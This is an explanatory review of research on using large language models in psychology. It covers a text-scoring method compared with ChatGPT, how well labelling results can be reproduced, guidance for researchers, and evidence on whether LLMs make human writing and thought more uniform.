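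Dehghani's group also compared ChatGPT with Contextualized Construct Representation (CCR), a method that uses a psychological questionnaire to score text. *The seven virtues of Samurai*, a study of moral concerns in texts, describes three steps. The researcher chooses a validated questionnaire, then uses a language model to turn each item and each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The last step is to measure how similar the vectors are, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

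similarity(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A text's score for the trait is its average similarity to all the items.

Unlike a word count, CCR can detect that a text is about family duty even if it shares no words with the questionnaire. It is also easier to interpret than a chatbot's rating, because a researcher can see which items raised the score. However, a text that attacks a value may resemble an item that endorses it, so a high score doesn't always mean agreement.

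The test used essays by people who had also completed questionnaires on their values, politics and thinking style, among other things. When ChatGPT estimated a whole trait directly, CCR did much better, by 2.25 standard deviations. When ChatGPT predicted the answer to each questionnaire item and the researchers combined the predictions, the two methods tied. The tie is weak evidence that they are equally good, because the confidence interval included a large advantage for either method. ChatGPT's improvement when predicting individual answers suggests that psychological theory can help both LLMs and small models.

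CCR's developers were Atari, Ali Omrani and Dehghani, all authors of the 2024 article. It cites their paper but doesn't point out that the method is their own. That is no reason to dismiss the result, but tests by other groups would carry more weight. Other work on CCR includes one more study by a developer of the method:

- *Surveying the Dead Minds* (2024), which Atari co-wrote, applied it to classical Chinese texts, where a fine-tuned version beat GPT-4 with few-shot prompts on most tasks. Because of the cost, GPT-4 had only one round of a test that CCR went through 20 times.
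- *From prediction to measurement* found that CCR gave valid measures of depression in three datasets, including patients' accounts of their history and social media posts.
- Teitelbaum and Simchon (2025), in *Neural text embeddings in psychological research*, compare it with two related methods and warn of methodological problems that can arise with all such vectors.

### Can another researcher get the same labels?

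Abdurahman and colleagues repeated their labelling experiment with a prompt that defined the moral foundations in a different order. The definitions stayed the same, but the resulting labels changed a great deal.

| Foundation | Change in GPT-3.5's likelihood of choosing the label |
|---|---|
| Care | −56% |
| Equality | −62% |
| Loyalty | −33% |
| Authority | +71% |
| Purity | +164% |

A researcher who ran only one version could have reported that purity was rare or common, depending on the order of a list. The group also found that adding an introduction to a personality questionnaire lowered ChatGPT's extraversion score by about half a standard deviation.

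Rathje and colleagues had more reassuring results. They ran GPT-4 Turbo twice on tweets in eight African languages, one day apart, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was between 0.93 and 0.99, and it was still 0.95 when they translated a prompt about emotions from English into Indonesian. The two sets of results are compatible because a model can answer the same question consistently and still be sensitive to a change in the question, particularly when the categories are as hard to tell apart as moral foundations.

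Agreement over one day is also weak evidence of agreement over a year, since companies update and withdraw their models. Abdurahman, Salkhordeh Ziabari and colleagues (2025) give an example in *A Primer for Evaluating Large Language Models in Social-Science Research*. In March 2023, GPT-4 could tell whether a number was prime 84% of the time. By June its accuracy had fallen to 51%, probably because an update had stopped it from reasoning step by step.

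An open model avoids this problem. In the 2024 article, the group used consumer hardware to run a 7-billion-parameter model based on Meta's LLaMA. Its F1 for moral language was 0.23, about the same as GPT-3.5's zero-shot score. Both scores were below the word counter's, so the open model's results could be repeated exactly but were still poor. Researchers now have much better open models. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick did nearly as well as Claude Sonnet 4, though both open models are far too large to run on an ordinary computer.

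### Advice for researchers

The 2025 primer, whose last author is Dehghani, turns the previous year's warnings into a checklist for researchers and journal reviewers. Its main recommendation is to compare the model's output with human data in each new study, unless earlier work has validated that model for the same task. For example, three people and an LLM might each code the same 100 of 1,000 written answers. If the LLM's codes match theirs closely enough, it can code the other 900 alone.

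The primer also asks researchers to:

- share their prompts, code and settings
- report the exact version of the model and the date they used it
- run the model several times, or otherwise account for randomness in its output
- test other prompts where the conclusion depends on the wording, or justify the one they chose.

Preregistration (publishing a study's plan in advance) is optional. The primer is more open to simulation than the 2024 article's heading, but treats it as an unproven use that needs the same checks.

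Comparing an LLM with people works only if the human data come from people, and researchers who recruit online can no longer assume they do. APS Observer's *How Should Psychologists Use AI and Big Data?* describes a study by Asher and colleagues, who analysed the keystrokes of 928 online participants in 2025. About 9% appeared to have submitted answers taken from an AI system or another outside source.

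The same article, from the magazine of the Association for Psychological Science, lists the primer among nine recommended guides. GUIDE-LLM, a reporting checklist for behavioural and social science, is another sign that the field has taken up this advice. More than 80 experts designed it, according to LMU's *We introduce GUIDE-LLM* (2026). Neither the list nor the checklist shows how many researchers follow the advice.

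In *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, another of the nine guides, Lin (2025) cites the group's 2024 article on GPTology, which warned about simulating people with language models, as a reason to develop better methods for doing so. Lin recommends comparing several models, varying the wording and language of prompts, testing items that are not in the training data, and giving personas psychological detail as well as demographic categories. Lin treats simulation as a supplement to human participants, useful for trying out questionnaires or exploring populations that researchers cannot easily reach.

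For such populations, there may be no human answers to compare with the simulated ones. The published version of *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* therefore describes three kinds of validation (direct, indirect and generative) for researchers with different kinds of data. It also recommends open models by default. Kong Meng Liew, an editor at the journal that published both guides, introduces the list in APS Observer. Liew calls replacing human participants with AI "a concerning trend" and presents Lin's framework as a way to judge when simulation is appropriate.

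## Do language models make people themselves more alike?

In more recent work, Dehghani asks whether LLMs are reducing the variety among people as well as misrepresenting it. He and his co-authors call this homogenization, a loss of variety in how people write, what views they express or how they reason. A polished email can sound like everyone else's while its author still thinks and talks as before, so evidence that texts are becoming more alike doesn't necessarily show that people are.

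### The proposed feedback loop

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, describe a loop:

1. Training leads LLMs to favour common patterns over rare ones.
2. Huge numbers of people use the same few models and pick up those patterns.
3. Their writing enters the training data of later models.

In USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* (2026), Dehghani said that as people rely more on LLMs, their output becomes part of shared knowledge, and "that same material gets used to train the next generation of AI".

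Models probably favour common patterns more because of tuning than because of next-word prediction. Padmakumar and He (2023) had people write argumentative essays alone, with an untuned model, or with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. The essays became more alike with InstructGPT, but not with the untuned model.

Retraining may matter less than the loop suggests. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model a writing style as a list of how often each feature, such as a phrase or sentence type, occurs. Writer i settles on a mixture of a preferred style, r_i, and the LLM's style, q:

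p_i = (1 − λ) r_i + λ q

Here λ is the pressure to conform, from 0 to 1. If it is the same for everyone, the difference between two writers is:

p_i − p_j = (1 − λ)(r_i − r_j)

The LLM's style cancels out, so when λ is 0.5, the differences between writers halve whether or not developers retrain the LLM on what people write. Retraining changes the style people converge on but doesn't bring them closer together. This result assumes that preferred styles never change. If years of reading AI text altered people's preferences, their styles could keep converging. Thejaswi and colleagues used simulated writers, so they cannot tell whether real people's preferences would change.

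### Writing before and after ChatGPT

The main evidence comes from Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, which Nature Human Behaviour published in 2026. Dehghani supervised the project, which covered seven datasets and more than 880,000 texts.

The team first looked for a change after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They collected 318,490 stories from a Reddit writing forum, 379,583 articles from the local news network Patch, and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers from the research repository arXiv. They scored each text on five features of complexity, including the share of different words and the distance between grammatically linked words, and calculated how much the scores varied between texts each month. Low variance means the texts are similarly complex, though they may still differ in tone or opinion.

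A statistical model separated the trend before the release from any jump and any later change in trend. The researchers also estimated the monthly share of AI-written texts and ran a Granger test to check whether adding past AI use improves a forecast of variance based only on past variance.

| Source | Variance before ChatGPT | Jump at release | Trend afterwards | Did AI use improve the forecast? |
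|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Falling | None detected | Fell faster | Yes |
| Reddit | No clear trend | None detected | Fell | Yes |
| Patch News | Rising slightly | Sharp drop | Fell | Not significantly |

Variance fell in all three sources, which suggests but doesn't establish that LLMs were the cause. On arXiv, abstracts had been growing more uniform since at least 2018, although the decline in variance became nearly three times as steep after the release. At Patch, variance dropped almost immediately, when few contributors could have been using ChatGPT regularly.

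The forecasting results are also fragile. The Reddit test used 20 months of past values for both AI use and variance, which meant estimating about 40 coefficients from about 60 months of data. The Patch result is weak evidence in either direction because the data end only a year after ChatGPT's release.

The estimates of AI use come from Binoculars, a detector that flags text that another language model can easily predict. In benchmark tests it caught more than 95% of AI text and wrongly flagged less than 1% of human text. Nobody has systematically tested it on text that people and LLMs wrote together, which is probably the most common kind of AI-assisted writing. Sourati and colleagues think the detector therefore underestimates AI use. They did not preregister their studies.

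### What polishing does to a text

An experiment can isolate the effect of an LLM better than a trend can. The team had three LLMs rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 arXiv abstracts from before ChatGPT, using 12 prompts such as "Rephrase the following text". They found that rewriting reduced the variance in complexity by 21% to 50%. The table shows the changes for two of the prompts, calculated from the rounded variances in the article.

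| Model and prompt | arXiv abstracts | Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5, improve grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −21% | −16% |
| Gemini Pro, improve grammar | −18% | −24% |
| Llama 3 70B, rephrase | −29% | −51% |
| Llama 3 70B, improve grammar | **+23%** | −24% |

Eleven of the 12 changes are reductions, though the reduction when Gemini Pro rephrased Reddit stories was not statistically significant. The exception was Llama 3, which made arXiv abstracts more varied when asked to improve their grammar. That increase was reliable by one of the study's two statistical checks but narrowly not by the other. Polishing therefore usually makes complexity more uniform, but the effect depends on the model and the prompt. All three models are several generations old.

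The rewritten texts mostly kept their meaning, judging by an automatic comparison in which 87% of similarity scores were above 0.95 out of 1. Four of the researchers also rated 20 pairs of Reddit texts and found almost no differences in content, though the sample was small and the raters had a stake in the result. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared LLM revisions of 86 essays, made in response to expert feedback, with the human writers' own revisions. The LLMs changed the writing throughout and roughly doubled the use of both positive and negative emotional language. Such changes can give a different impression of what an author feels even when the topic and main points stay the same.

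Rewriting experiments also exaggerate what happens in practice, because they apply one LLM to every text. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) examines the traces that authors' native languages leave in research abstracts. These traces had weakened since LLMs arrived, but having an LLM rewrite the abstracts weakened them by more than that. The researchers call the rewriting result an upper bound on the effect of current practice, since many authors use LLMs selectively or not at all.

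The effect also depends on the instructions given to the model. Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, had GPT-5-mini revise 1,375 student essays in three ways. Variance in how the essays held together fell by 70% to 78%, but their perspectives became more varied. Specifically asking the model to strengthen the argument and add rebuttals also made the depth of argument more varied, while vaguer requests made it less varied. However, the students took no part in the revisions, and another LLM, GPT-5, measured these features.

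### Can polished text still reveal its author?

Psychologists study writing partly because it contains clues about the writer. Sourati and colleagues tested whether those clues remain after polishing. They used student essays, Facebook posts, speeches in the US Congress and reactions to news articles, all by people whose traits were known from questionnaires or public records. They trained classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, to predict the traits from the original texts, then applied the classifiers to polished versions.

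| Trait | F1, original text | F1, polished text | F1, random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Gender | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Political party | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Personality | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Empathy | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Moral values | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The average loss of about 0.06 was a large share of the classifiers' advantage over guessing, because they were not very accurate to begin with. They lost about 85% of that advantage for age group and between about a third and a half for the other traits.

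After a text was polished, the classifiers also erred in particular directions, more often labelling its author as older, male, Democratic, strongly concerned with morality and less empathetic. The classifiers for age, gender and party were trained only on congressional speeches, from a collection that goes back to the 1870s, so their errors are poor evidence that a reader today would think an older man wrote a polished email.

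The classifiers were never trained on polished text, so their weaker performance on it may partly reflect an unfamiliar style. Polishing could have left clues that a retrained classifier would find. A further study avoids this problem by measuring how traits relate to certain kinds of words. Polishing left some links unchanged, such as the correlation between valuing purity and using religious words, which was 0.21 both before and after. Women used more negative emotion words than men, but polishing shrank that gap from 0.25 to 0.09 standard deviations.

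Other links that the team counts as lost barely changed. The correlation between loyalty and words about friends fell from 0.075 to 0.060, and the one between extraversion and pronouns fell from 0.064 to 0.055. Both stopped being statistically significant, but such small drops are not good evidence that the links vanished. Polishing weakens some clues to identity, but counting the links that lose significance overstates how many.

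### Signs that variety persists or returns

In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) dispute the claim of homogenization. They analysed the full text of 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. Vocabulary became more varied, and sentence rhythm did not become more uniform. Writing grew denser and harder to read, but the shift towards longer words began before any author could have used an LLM. Kosch and colleagues conclude that LLMs accelerated an existing trend.

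The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Vocabulary can become richer within papers while variety between them falls, since every author could adopt the same richer style. In the data Sourati's team collected, average complexity rose while its variance fell. The most direct test of convergence at CHI measured how much phrasing papers shared. Shared phrasing began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT, and returned to its historical level in 2026. This return is the best sign so far that a loss of variety can reverse, although it was seen at only one conference and has lasted only a year.

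Writers also seem to avoid words once they recognize them as signs of LLM use. According to Kosch and colleagues, Geng and Trotta found that several such words became much rarer in early 2024, while less conspicuous words, such as "significant", kept spreading. Avoiding a few well-known words may therefore hide the influence of LLMs without ending it.

### From shared wording to shared thinking

The best evidence that LLMs change people, not only their writing, comes from speech and opinions. Yakura and colleagues found that words typical of LLMs were spreading in unscripted academic talk on podcasts. They compared the trend with an estimate of what would have happened without ChatGPT and concluded that its release was the cause. Jakesch and colleagues gave 1,506 people a writing assistant that favoured one side of a debate about social media. It influenced both what people wrote and the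 opinions they reported afterwards. The experiment shows that an LLM can persuade people, but the researchers had deliberately biased this one.

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani use such findings to make an argument about diversity of language, perspective and reasoning. The evidence on reasoning is the thinnest. In experiments on creativity, people who used ChatGPT produced more ideas, and more detailed ones, but their ideas were more alike. Much of the other evidence concerns how LLMs reason. For example, prompting GPT-4o to think step by step made it four times slower to learn a classification task with exceptions to the rule. This doesn't show that people who use GPT-4o start to reason in the same way.

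The largest claim Sourati and his co-authors make, that homogenization threatens collective intelligence, is a forecast, and they acknowledge that nobody has tracked the long-term effects of relying on LLMs. The claim draws on Hong and Page (2004), who argued that groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of the most able ones. Hong and Page used a mathematical model and simulated problem solvers, so applying their result to societies that use chatbots takes several further steps.

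They also concede that too much variety makes coordination harder, and that a standard language can reduce bias against people who speak nonstandard dialects. Less distinctive writing also protects privacy. But standardizing a person's writing could remove the repetition and missing words that are early signs of Alzheimer's disease. Whether standardization helps therefore depends on who is reading and why, because a job applicant may want to hide clues that a doctor needs to see.

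### WHELM and the proposed remedies

If people do converge, they may not converge on a neutral style. In a 2026 policy article, Yalda Daryani, Sourati and Dehghani describe LLMs' outlook as WHELM: Western, high-income, educated, liberal and male. The term resembles WEIRD but adds politics and gender. According to USC Dornsife, they argue that LLMs emphasize individual freedom and fairness over tradition, authority and community. Even in languages other than English, LLMs often give American or European examples, such as US holidays.

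*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) offers some support for the idea that language models make people themselves more alike. AI suggestions changed how writers described their own culture, even though the writers could reject them.

The policy article recommends changes at three stages of development:

- **Training data:** include more material from underrepresented languages, regions and traditions.
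- **Tuning:** add culturally diverse examples, and consult social scientists who work with the communities concerned.
- **Evaluation:** let reviewers judge answers by several cultural standards. Companies already hire reviewers in many countries but train them to apply Western criteria.

The change to evaluation may matter most, because new data will make little difference if reviewers keep rewarding the same style. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani add that the variety must reflect real human differences rather than random variation. Pushing a model too far from its training data can make it invent facts more often. They also suggest studying whether people keep more of their own ideas if they wait before turning to an LLM.

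Personalized models are another option. In simulations by Thejaswi and colleagues, models that adapted to each writer preserved differences that a single shared model reduced. Their analysis also suggests that individual restraint may not be enough, because a writer who conforms gets the full benefit of clearer prose while everyone shares the loss of variety. People may therefore conform more than is good for the group.
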